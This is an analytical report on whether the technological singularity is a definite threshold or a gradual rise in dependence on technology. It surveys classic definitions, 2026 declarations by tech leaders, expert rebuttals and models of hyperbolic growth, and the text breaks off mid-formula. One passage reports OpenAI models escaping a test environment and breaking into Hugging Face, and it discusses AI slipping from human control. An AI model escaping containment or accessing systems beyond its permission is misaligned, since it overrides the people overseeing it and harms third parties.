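# Whether the technological singularity has a definite threshold or is gradual dependence on technology

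## What does "technological singularity" mean, and what could its threshold be?

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which people can no longer follow, predict or control technological change. Mathematicians, novelists and engineers have written about it since the 1950s, and until recently most of them placed it in the future. On 19 August 2026, the payments company Stripe told its investors in a letter that it had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" and had operated on that basis ever since (Stripe, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* published the full letter the same day.

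Stripe's founders, the brothers Patrick and John Collison, made a smaller claim than the word "singularity" suggests. They conceded that the term is fuzzy and perhaps overused, and they distanced themselves from the "millenarian forecasts" that usually come with it. They had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", for example in how fast people were founding new companies, and had decided to take this "phase change" seriously. The letter mentions no event on 1 January, so the date is a convention.

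An inflection is different from a phase change, though. In the loose business sense, an inflection is a point where the same quantity starts growing faster. A phase change is what happens when water boils. The temperature rises gradually, and then the liquid turns into a gas with different properties. Only a phase change involves a threshold, meaning a condition that holds after some point but not before it, and that makes what follows different in kind. A surge in new companies could be a sign of such a threshold, but it could equally be part of a very long, continuous rise in how much people rely on machines. Choosing between those readings requires knowing what the threshold would be a threshold of, and the classic authors give several answers.

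### The classic definitions

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value grows towards infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the technological term to this usage, with the rate of progress as the function.

The earliest known application of the term "singularity" to human history comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, and is known only through his friend Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled it in a 1958 obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was bringing to human life. As Ulam remembered it, von Neumann thought this progress seemed to be approaching some essential singularity in history, after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In recounting the remark, Ulam does not mention thinking machines or specify what the break would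 consist of.

The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from I. J. Good, a statistician at Oxford. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965, begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called this unquestionable, but his argument establishes only the first improvement. For an explosion to follow, each new machine must also be able to design a better one, and Good's definition does not guarantee that.

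Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not call any of this a singularity.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered the creation of superhuman minds essential to the singularity. He thought such minds could come from a computer, a large network together with its users, people closely linked to computers, or biology that raises human intelligence. He also emphasized, as Good had not, that people can no longer foresee events once more intelligent beings drive them. Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) quotes his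 description of this as the point where "models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution because it involved an "intellectual runaway". Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* notes that he also guessed the triggering event would surprise even the researchers involved.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He describes the singularity as a future period when technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He dates it to 2045, by which time he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In Vinge's account, people can no longer follow events once superhuman minds arrive, whereas Kurzweil expects people to become those minds.

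In 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided views of the singularity into three schools. The accelerating-change school (Kurzweil) holds that technology follows smooth exponential curves, which can be used to predict approximately when advances will arrive. The event-horizon school (Vinge) holds that nobody can predict what will happen after superhuman intelligence arrives. The intelligence-explosion school (Good) holds that minds able to improve minds create a self-reinforcing loop. Yudkowsky observed that the mild versions of these claims support one another, while the strong versions contradict one another. If Kurzweil can predict arrival dates from a smooth curve, the future is much more predictable than Vinge thought, and an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would disrupt that curve.

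In their introduction to the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden and his colleagues reduced the literature to acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That fairly summarizes what its authors have in common, but acceleration and discontinuity fit together awkwardly because a curve can keep steepening forever without a break.

### Five tests for a threshold

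These definitions contain five answers to what changes at the singularity. The list is this report's own, and no author above proposes all five.

- A break in growth: output, or some other measure of progress, leaves its old trend for a much faster one.
- Superhuman capability: a machine, or a system that includes machines, does better than the best people at practically all intellectual work.
- Self-sustaining feedback: each round of technical improvement produces the next without a growing supply of human effort.
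- Failure of prediction: ways of forecasting that worked before the point stop working after it.
- Irreversibility: people can no longer get back to the earlier state of affairs, even if they want to.

Growth comes from von Neumann and Kurzweil, capability and feedback from Good, and prediction from Vinge. Irreversibility is explicit in Kurzweil and implied by von Neumann's remark that human affairs could not continue as before. Loss of control appears in most popular definitions, but it is not listed separately because prediction and irreversibility already cover it. People lose control of a system when they cannot foresee what it will do or cannot undo what it has done.

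A technology can pass one test and fail the rest. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades without setting off runaway improvement. A war or a pandemic can ruin economic forecasts without involving intelligent machines, and an economy could double its growth rate and remain predictable. Passing one test therefore doesn't show that the other four are met, unless there is an argument that the first leads to the others. Good and Vinge both thought they had such an argument. They expected capability to lead to feedback, and feedback to make the future unpredictable.

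Writers also differ, often without noticing, over whether the singularity is an event, a period of rapid change, or a lasting state. Good described an event, the building of a particular machine. Kurzweil explicitly defines it as a period. Von Neumann and Vinge cared most about the state that follows, in which the old arrangements no longer hold.

Whether the singularity is an event, a period or a state affects what would count as evidence for it. Evidence for an event would have to show what happened and on what date. A period can be identified only by comparing it with the times before and after, so people living through one cannot be sure whether the rapid change is temporary or will last. Calling the singularity a state requires some reason to think it will last. A period of rapid change need not involve a threshold, since change can speed up and then slow down, leaving the world different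 only in degree.

### What the speakers of 2026 claimed

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, spoke first. Kahn reports that Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", which describes it as an event that has just happened. The quoted remark includes no test for whether it has. On 22 July he posted on X that "We are in the Singularity", which describes a period or a state, and this time he gave some reasons. According to Live Science, he pointed to AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. According to Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן*, a report from Israel, he added that AI already surpasses humans in many fields.

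That is a weaker version of the capability test. Good required a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities. "Many fields" is a much lower standard, and pocket calculators met a version of it in the 1970s.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded, saying that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". Reports disagree about where he said it: Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, places the remark after Google's developer conference on 20 May, while Kahn places it on a Stanford podcast. In Shivam's account, Hassabis also called the current progress of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps on their own) a dress rehearsal, which implies that the threshold lies ahead. He did not say what the threshold would be, though his choice of agents as the sign of its approach suggests that it concerns capability. The foothills metaphor also suggests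 a gradual rise, in which the start of the singularity may be hard to identify.

Shivam also counts a March statement by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among the year's declarations. But Huang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine with human-level ability in every area, had in effect arrived. Someone can accept that and still deny that an intelligence explosion has begun.

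Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) opens with this remark. Srugim says Musk followed Altman a few days later, but the Musk post that Shivam reproduces is dated three days before the podcast. Altman did not define the singularity. The closest Srugim's account comes to a reason is the claim that AI would automate 30% to 40% of human tasks and bring the greatest economic upheaval since the Industrial Revolution. This would be a break in economic growth, and most of it is a forecast.

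Altman gave his considered view in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, and it is harder to reconcile with a threshold than what he said on the podcast. He opened by declaring that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. In AI circles, "takeoff" means the moment when AI begins to improve itself (Fortune, 2025). Yet Altman described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI system rewriting its own code without human help. Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for Good's loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research.

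Later in the essay, Altman wrote that the singularity happens bit by bit. He argued that exponential progress looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, but is all one smooth curve. If so, "past the event horizon" can only be a figure of speech, because no point on a smooth curve differs in kind from its neighbours.

Stripe relied on growth, since the Collisons' evidence was a change in business trends. The size of that change is a question for economic history. They also warned investors in their letter that the world "is becoming harder to predict", which is a matter of degree. In the same letter, they were confident enough to forecast that more than ten of Stripe's products would each bring in over $100 million of net revenue by the end of the year.

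The fullest case came in October from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Five months earlier, Clark (2026) had published a short story in *Import AI 458* that tried to imagine a good singularity. In his Per Jacobsson Lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok, he said of the singularity that "this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun". According to Asianet Newsable (2026), he reasoned that AI systems have started to contribute to research in mathematics, physics and biology, and that better AI helps scientists make discoveries that improve technology and infrastructure, which lets people build better AI.

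Clark relied on a broader feedback loop than Good's. It passes through laboratories, power stations and human scientists, each of whom he expects to supervise hundreds or thousands of AI colleagues. A loop with that many people in it is not obviously self-sustaining. He said the singularity "is here", but he expects science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". He also discussed an extreme scenario, modelled by Anthropic's economists, in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9% a year.

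Kahn reports that Clark, taking his definition from Vinge, described the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that humans struggle to match. This definition keeps the consequence Vinge described but leaves out its cause, the creation of superhuman intelligence. A very large number of systems, each less able than a good scientist, might greatly speed up science without any superhuman mind existing. Clark did mention "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job" on a panel at the same meetings, according to KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026). But he was complaining that the law regulates his children's toys more strictly than AI, so the phrase carries little weight as a technical claim.

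All these speakers run companies that build AI or, in Stripe's case, collect payments for most of the leading firms that do. Their commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not settle whether they are wrong. Clark's interest is mixed, since he used his lecture to ask for stronger testing and oversight of his own industry.

### The experts' replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, denied that the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman believed it had. In comments that Shivam reports, Russell pointed out that Altman had said only a month earlier that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. That expectation is inconsistent with thinking that AI research already sustains itself in 2026.

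The inference holds if "singularity" means Good's loop, which is how Russell and most specialists understand it. If Altman meant an economic transformation, he was discussing a different subject and there is no contradiction. Partial automation also adds little to the case for the loop. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, but this doesn't establish who decides what to write.

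Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville rejected the declarations, although he has long argued that nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," he said. He was speaking before Stripe's letter, but his remark counts most against it, because faster growth in company formation is only rapid progress until someone connects it to one of the other tests.

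Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney approached the feedback test differently, noting that current models do not learn while they run. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. To some people this looked like the moment when machines escaped human control. But in remarks quoted by Srugim, Riemer and Peter noted that the model was exactly the same after the break-in as before and had learned nothing from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly spoke of only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in systems that still lack continual learning, though he also thought, by analogy with falling into a black hole, that people might cross the threshold without noticing.

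This objection is strong against anyone who treats the Hugging Face incident as proof, but it seems weaker against the loop in general. Good's machine needed only to design a better successor, not to improve itself while running. A model with frozen parameters could in principle design one as well as any other model could, just as a human engineer can design a faster computer without becoming faster.

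Other critics set a higher threshold. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto objected that AI systems "do not want anything", and Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group asked for machines that set their own goals and sustain themselves. Neither requirement appears in Good's definition, which concerns only what a machine can do. A system without desires could still set off an intelligence explosion if its owners told it to.

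The most systematic reply came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he first complained that none of the executives had said what they meant. That was fair in July, but it would be less fair to Clark, who offered a definition and an argument in October. Marcus then went through the candidate meanings. He argued that Kurzweil's version has not happened, because people have not merged with computers. He also thought that prediction has not collapsed, but he gave this point a single sentence and relied on someone else's post. For Good's version, he used ten feats from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, all of which a machine as good as the best humans should manage. By his own count, current systems managed no more than two.

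He was writing in the days after Altman's podcast, and new evidence of what AI can do has appeared since. In October, as Kahn describes, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. Checking the proofs may take mathematicians months or years. Results on that scale should raise anyone's estimate of what machines can do, but they are confined to one subject, while Good's definition covers all intellectual activities.

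Marcus wrote that "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to." He noted that a person at OpenAI had started the exercise that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and said a physical barrier would have prevented it. The author James Barrat, the only respondent in Shivam's round-up who sided with Altman, concluded from the same incident that AI had already "slipped from our control". Marcus is more persuasive about the incident, because failing to contain a test doesn't mean people are unable to stop it. But he added that greed is the main reason people leave the systems on, and an ability to shut them off that nobody is willing to use is weaker evidence of control than he suggests.

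Experts can agree on a definition of the singularity and still disagree about whether it has begun. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) found two South African specialists who accepted the same test but reached different conclusions.

### The view that there is no threshold

Near the end of his reply, Marcus doubted that there will ever be a single moment that later generations call the singularity. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and that machines advance quickly along some and slowly along others. Altman is much more optimistic, but his smooth curve also implies that there will be no single moment. Both remarks suggest a rival account centred on dependence on technology.

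Dependence on a technology is how much people would lose, and for how long, if they had to do without it. It varies in degree. A broken dishwasher is a nuisance, while the failure of a city's water pumps would force residents to leave within days.

The rival view is that reliance on machines has been rising for centuries and the events of 2026 continue that rise. People handed over spinning and weaving, then arithmetic, then the routing of telephone calls, and they are now handing over programming and some mathematics. At each step, some people felt that they had lost control of events. A defender of this view can accept every observation that Musk, Stripe and Clark reported, including the surge in new companies and the solved problems, but deny that any of it marks a threshold between one kind of world and another. The date on Stripe's letter would then be a conventional cutoff in a gradual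 change, like the legal age of majority.

The obvious difficulty for this account is that a steady cause can have an abrupt effect, as when steadily heated water starts to boil. Showing that AI has improved smoothly would not show that its consequences must arrive smoothly. The threshold view has a similar difficulty. Its defenders need to say what corresponds to the boiling point, and those who made the declarations of 2026 either don't specify it or give different answers.

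The rival view isn't especially comforting either. Marcus is probably right that people could shut the machines off today, but that gets harder every year that hospitals, banks and software firms build more of their work around AI, even if no one ever builds an ultraintelligent machine.

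## Does accelerating growth contain a point where the curve or our forecasts break down?

Much discussion of the singularity relies on a picture of a curve that stays almost flat for a long time, then bends sharply upwards. Whether that apparent bend is a threshold depends on the kind of growth. Exponential growth has no real bend, while hyperbolic growth, which is rarer, reaches infinity on a definite date.

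### Exponential growth has no special point

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage over equal periods of time. In symbols, dN/dt = aN, where N is the quantity, dN/dt is how fast it rises, and a is a constant growth rate. The doubling time is about 0.69/a, which doesn't depend on N or the date. Something that grows by 7% a year therefore doubles roughly every ten years, whether it starts from ten or ten billion.

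The apparent bend comes from the scale of the graph. Suppose someone plots a quantity that doubles every ten years from 1926 to 2026. The final value is about a thousand times the first, so the early decades lie flat along the bottom and the curve seems to take off around 2000. If the graph continues to 2056, the vertical axis has to cover eight times the range. The curve then looks flat around 2000 and seems to take off around 2030. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, the curve is a straight line.

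The technology writer Kevin Kelly turned this into an argument against Kurzweil in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He criticized Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", in which major events in the history of life and technology follow one another ever faster. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening then. Kelly argued that a person who drew the chart in 1800 would have found the singularity in 1800, and that the same would have happened when radio was invented or cities first appeared. He concluded that the singularity is always near and that its date is therefore meaningless.

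Kelly slightly misdescribes the chart by treating it as exponential. Exponential growth gives a straight line only when the vertical axis alone is logarithmic, but both axes of this chart are logarithmic. Its time axis counts years before the present, and a logarithmic axis never reaches zero. A line that slopes towards zero on such a chart will always seem to approach an infinite rate in the year from which the chart counts. This flaw differs from the one in the exponential graph, but in both cases the date moves with the observer, as Kelly's argument requires.

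Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that an exponential curve is smooth and looks the same everywhere, though he called Drum's extension invalid because nobody can properly continue a line along a logarithmic time axis. He also said he had never meant a point of infinite growth. He argued that a smooth curve can still have explosive effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The later growth from 10 million to 20 million and 40 million looked identical on a logarithmic plot but changed the world.

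This defence is reasonable, but it means the threshold isn't a feature of the growth curve. Tens of millions of nodes mattered because of how many people and businesses there were to connect, and the network's growth rate doesn't show that number. Someone has to find the threshold separately, as with the boiling point of heated water. Kurzweil doesn't say which doubling made the Internet transformative, and it's hard to see how he could.

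Kelly thought that societies do move to new levels of organisation, but that people living through the change could not perceive it, just as the first speakers of a language would not have noticed that they had begun to talk.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Kelly's argument works against exponential curves. It does not work against this equation:

dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with k greater than 0.

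Here the percentage growth rate is aN^k, so it rises as N rises. When k = 0, the equation is the exponential one again. The case k = 1, or dN/dt = aN², is easy to solve by following 1/N instead of N. By the chain rule, 1/N changes at a rate of −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which is −a. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, in a straight line:

1/N = 1/N₀ − at, which gives N = 1/(1/N₀ − at),

where N₀ is the starting value and t is the time since the start. A straight line that slopes downwards must reach zero. It does so when t = 1/(aN₀), and N is then infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, a date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value and so stops describing anything.

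The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner calculated this case for world population, taking a as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² per year and starting from 3.73 billion people in 1972. These values make 1/(aN₀) about 54 years, so the calculated population becomes infinite in 2026.

The doubling times also explain why this happens. When k = 1, the population doubles each time the remaining period halves. With 64 years to go, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after that takes 16, then 8, 4, 2 and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 64 years, whereas an exponential curve would need infinite time for them.

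Any positive k, however small, produces a date for the singularity. If the initial growth rate is r, it comes after 1/(kr) years. With initial growth of 2% a year, that means 50 years for k = 1, 500 years for k = 0.1 and 5,000 years for k = 0.01. Over a few decades, nobody could distinguish growth with k = 0.01 from ordinary exponential growth. The infinity therefore depends on an exact relationship holding all the way to the end, which a good fit to past data cannot establish.

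### The population equation of 1960

The best-known equation of this type came from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineering researchers at the University of Illinois. Their November 1960 paper in *Science* began with the standard models of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. They suggested that human populations might do the opposite, because people can communicate. A larger population can form a larger coalition against nature, raise its living standards and grow faster still.

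To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population running from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted three constants. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. In the notation used above, k is about 1.01. The curve missed the data points by about 7% on average. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, and the authors put the infinite population, which they called "doomsday", on Friday 13 November 2026.

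That was von Foerster's birthday, and Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* reports that he supposedly chose the exact day as a joke. The fit could not have supported a choice of day anyway, since its stated error was 5.5 years in either direction. As TIME explained in 1960, von Foerster did not believe in the literal prediction. He was using it to argue for birth control and for a mechanism, which he called a "peoplo-stat", that would hold the population steady through measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. (He had three.)

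In 2000 there were 26.87 years left, and 26.87 to the power 0.99 is about 26.0. Dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives 6.9 billion people. The table compares the formula's results for 2000 and two other years with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Equation of 1960 | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

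Forty years after publication, the forecast was about 12% too high, which is respectable for such a crude formula. Twenty years later, it was more than three times the true figure. In 2026, the world has about 8.3 billion people, and the population is growing by less than 1% a year.

### When and why population left the curve

The date when population departed from the equation depends on whether one measures its size or its growth rate. Its size stayed ahead of the equation's predictions for decades. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the equation's publication and the predicted doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots later data against the curve, puts the departure at around 2000.

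The growth rate fell below the equation's prediction much earlier than population did. The equation makes the rate rise without limit, but the actual rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined. By 1980 it was about 1.8%, while the equation required 2.1%. By 2020 it was about 1%, while the equation required 14%. Population stayed above the prediction for so long only because it had built up a lead in the 1950s and 1960s, when it grew faster than the equation predicted.

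The total in any accelerating trend can stay on course for years after the process behind it has changed, and this has misled careful people. *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 letter to *Science* by Umpleby, titled to say that world population was "Still Ahead of Schedule". That was correct about the number of people, but the feedback the equation assumed had already stopped.

Population growth slowed because people had smaller families. Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024) puts the worldwide average at more than five children per woman in 1970 and about 2.3 now. That is close to the "little above two" that von Foerster and his colleagues had hoped a peoplo-stat would achieve, and most of the world reached it without one. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the forecast's failure to the model's neglect of finite resources. Resources would have stopped the growth eventually,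 but they don't seem to be what slowed it, since birth rates fell most in countries that were getting richer and better fed.

The essayist Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the same change as a broken feedback loop. More people had meant more inventions, which supported more people, until prosperity no longer produced larger families. He suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers, though that depends on whether AI research can sustain itself.

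### What the critics objected

*Science* printed its first batch of letters in *Doomsday* in March 1961, including one from Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961). One objection in the debate was that a human pregnancy takes nine months, which rules out the last stretch of the curve. With k close to 1, the doubling time is half the time remaining, so from about May 2025 the population would have had to double in less than nine months. The equation was therefore bound to fail before its doomsday date, even with unlimited food and space.

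The demographer Ansley Coale was harsher, writing in 1961, according to Sciencing, that most demographers had taken the paper for a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny. The authors replied that they meant their equation to show that births and deaths alone do not explain human population growth, as they might for fruit flies, and recommended that Coale ask a physicist for help with the mathematics. Although Coale's side was right about the future, the authors had a point about earlier growth, since a population that learns to feed itself better as it grows does behave differently from fruit flies.

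Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot returned to their argument in a 1962 letter about "projections" and "forecasts". Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what would follow if certain rates continued, and "forecast" for a statement of what will happen. Read as a projection, their 1960 equation for population growth is useful because its impossible result, an infinite population, proves that at least one assumption must eventually fail, though not which one or when.

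### Dates that move with the model

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, argue that even the impossible result comes from the mathematics. They derive hyperbolic growth from a theory in which new things arise as combinations of existing ones. For population, they assume that growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, N(N − 1)/2, which is roughly proportional to N². This assumption gives the k = 1 equation again.

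That equation treats time as continuous, so growth feeds back into itself at every instant. In the discrete version, next year's population is this year's plus a constant times this year's squared. Adding and multiplying finite numbers always gives a finite number, so this version can run past any date without reaching infinity. Bellina and colleagues think the discrete version usually describes real systems better, and conclude that the supposed date of a singularity is practically useless for predicting when growth will reach its limits.

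Discrete time steps remove the infinity, but they don't make the forecast realistic. The k = 1 model, run in one-year steps from 1960 with constants that put the continuous singularity in late 2026, passes that date with tens of billions of people and reaches more than a quadrillion by 2034. Growth would have to stop in either version, but the discrete one gives no exact date for a singularity.

The dates are also sensitive to the data. Bellina and colleagues refitted the curve to population estimates from the years 1000 to 2020, and the singularity moved to 2084. They give a margin of error of only 0.6 years, although the new date is 57 years later than the one predicted in 1960. The margin measures how tightly the points fit the chosen curve and is little evidence that the curve is right. The predicted singularity was 67 years away in 1960 and, on the new fit, 64 years away in 2020, much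 as Kelly would have expected. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a doomsday in about 2100 also fits the data reasonably well, with a slightly different exponent.

The refitted dates for two lists of milestones in the history of life and civilisation were 2058 and 2016. The second date had already passed when the researchers calculated it, which they attribute to that list ending in 1950. But even in continuous time, the same theory of combinations gives no singularity for American patents, which have grown exponentially since about 1860.

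Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed in 1960 that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. All three would have been predicting roughly the same date, 2026, which was about twelve centuries away for Charlemagne. Bellina and colleagues misread these margins of error as distances to the singularity. By their account, Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have projected a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon would have projected one 30 years ahead, which would illustrate a singularity that is always near.

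If correct, this answers Kelly, because a true hyperbola goes to infinity at a fixed date, regardless of when it is observed. But the agreement among the forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use the same retrospective series, in which the figures for early centuries are educated guesses. Agreement also did not help the forecasters when the relationship they all relied on stopped holding.

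### Failure of prediction

Vinge claims that superhuman minds would force people to discard their models, and this claim does not require growth to become infinite. In Kelly's paraphrase, such minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to a slug. Kurzweil replies more moderately that seeing past the singularity is difficult, but people can still use their intelligence to make meaningful statements about what comes after it.

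A model's breakdown doesn't necessarily mean that we can no longer predict what it modeled. The 1960 equation gives no answer after November 2026, but demographers have several better methods and can forecast the population of 2030 quite well, because most of the people who will be alive then have already been born.

Forecasts also fail regularly without superhuman minds, so a failed forecast is not by itself evidence of a singularity. Robert Wyman recounts that in 1947 the US Census Bureau published a range of projections for the American population, and that within three years the actual population had exceeded the top of the range. The Bureau raised its projections, but the 1975 population was below the lowest forecast made four years earlier. In 2000 the census found six million more people than the Bureau had estimated three months before. Views of world population also varied widely.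 Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, noted that growth at the current rate would carry the population from 4 billion to about 15 billion by 2050, while some people believed it had already reached its ceiling.

The prediction test therefore requires evidence that the same methods, used to forecast the same subject equally far ahead, worked before some date and stopped working after it. A run of failed forecasts isn't enough. The subject and range must match because some things are much easier to predict than others. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while meteorologists lose most of their skill after a couple of weeks, and share prices were hard to predict long before AI. A threshold of the kind Vinge described would show up as a sudden and lasting rise in errors across many subjects that people used to forecast well. Failed forecasts about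 technology itself would be poor evidence, because people have never been good at predicting its course.

The result also depends on who is forecasting and what they want to know. Vinge's best argument is that only someone as intelligent as a superhuman mind could work out everything it would do. This holds for particular decisions but much less for outcomes. An amateur chess player cannot foresee a strong program's moves but can be almost certain of losing to it. If a superhuman machine had a known goal and the means to reach it, observers might predict the result more confidently than they can predict the result of a human effort. They would lose that advantage if nobody knew its goal. Whatever its goal, the machine would still have to wait for drug trials to finish or power stations to be built, and those delays would keep parts of the future fairly easy to foresee.

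This makes a sudden, general failure of prediction possible, but acceleration alone gives no reason to expect one. Prediction is more likely to get worse in some fields than in others. A software company whose three-year plans used to be reliable may now see them go out of date in six months, while a water company still forecasts demand as accurately as before.

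## Was the Industrial Revolution a singularity, and do growth figures show another one now?

An economy can grow at one exponential rate for centuries and then switch to a faster one. No point on an exponential curve is special, but a change from one rate to another could be a threshold. World output has gone through at least one such change, the Industrial Revolution, and a few writers believe this was the singularity.

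### Shalizi's checklist

The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the case in a very short blog post. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, wrote that the singularity had already happened, that people call it the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". (A past light cone is the physicists' term for everything that could already have affected us.)

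He listed the features people usually expect of a singularity and argued that the Industrial Revolution had all of them. Technology grew exponentially, but in ways that even geniuses failed to forecast. Human life, society and ecology changed profoundly. Age-old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Markets and modern bureaucracies, which he described as vast, inhuman systems for processing information, grew up and kept absorbing more of the world.

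Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion" and offered no evidence for most items beyond the word "check". Some of them are easy to support. A letter from London to India took months in 1800, and by the 1870s a telegram took hours. The fusion with machines is harder to support, since a mill hand who keeps pace with a loom has not merged with it in the way Kurzweil expects.

His list covers two of the five tests well: a break in growth and a failure of prediction. The steady expansion of markets and bureaucracies somewhat resembles self-sustaining feedback. He says that these systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", so he doesn't claim that anything passed Good's test of capability. Whether they should count as superhuman anyway is a separate question.

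Shalizi's end date is harder to defend. The economic historian Brad DeLong adopted his idea but divided the change into two stages, with 1750 to 1870 opening up the possibilities and 1870 to 2010 setting the patterns for the future. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson is closer to Shalizi. In *The Singularity*, he argues that the curve has flattened since the great change and that later inventions only refine earlier ones, as the Boeing 777 refined the DC-3. Output figures support DeLong's later date. World output grew about 37-fold during the twentieth century, and most of that growth came after 1918. Shalizi could reply that he was describing new kinds of institution and experience, not output, but that would not explain why exponential growth is the first item on his list.

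### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, tried to quantify the comparison. He argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that world history consists of a few long eras, each with its own steady rate of exponential growth, and that the switches between them should be called singularities.

| Era | Output doubled about every | Speed-up over the era before | Time taken to switch |
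|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | – | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 250-fold | a few thousand years |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold | a few hundred years |

Each switch between eras took much less time than a single doubling had taken in the era before. Hanson concludes that only agriculture and industry changed the growth rate, and that fire, writing and computers, though important, happened within an era and did not change its rate.

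If a third switch followed the same pattern, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson says the world economy would then double in a week to a month, but his figures work out to about three weeks to three months (15 years divided by 250 and by 60). He also says that if the switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal. Within two more years, it might have grown a million-fold.

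The shorter doubling time comes from an earlier technical paper, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson first added up four exponential curves, one for each mode of growth. The fit was good, but one curve, which doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, matched no recognisable kind of economy. It seemed to be there only because the change to industry was too slow for a simple sum to reproduce.

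He therefore combined the modes with a formula that lets each switch be fast or slow:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

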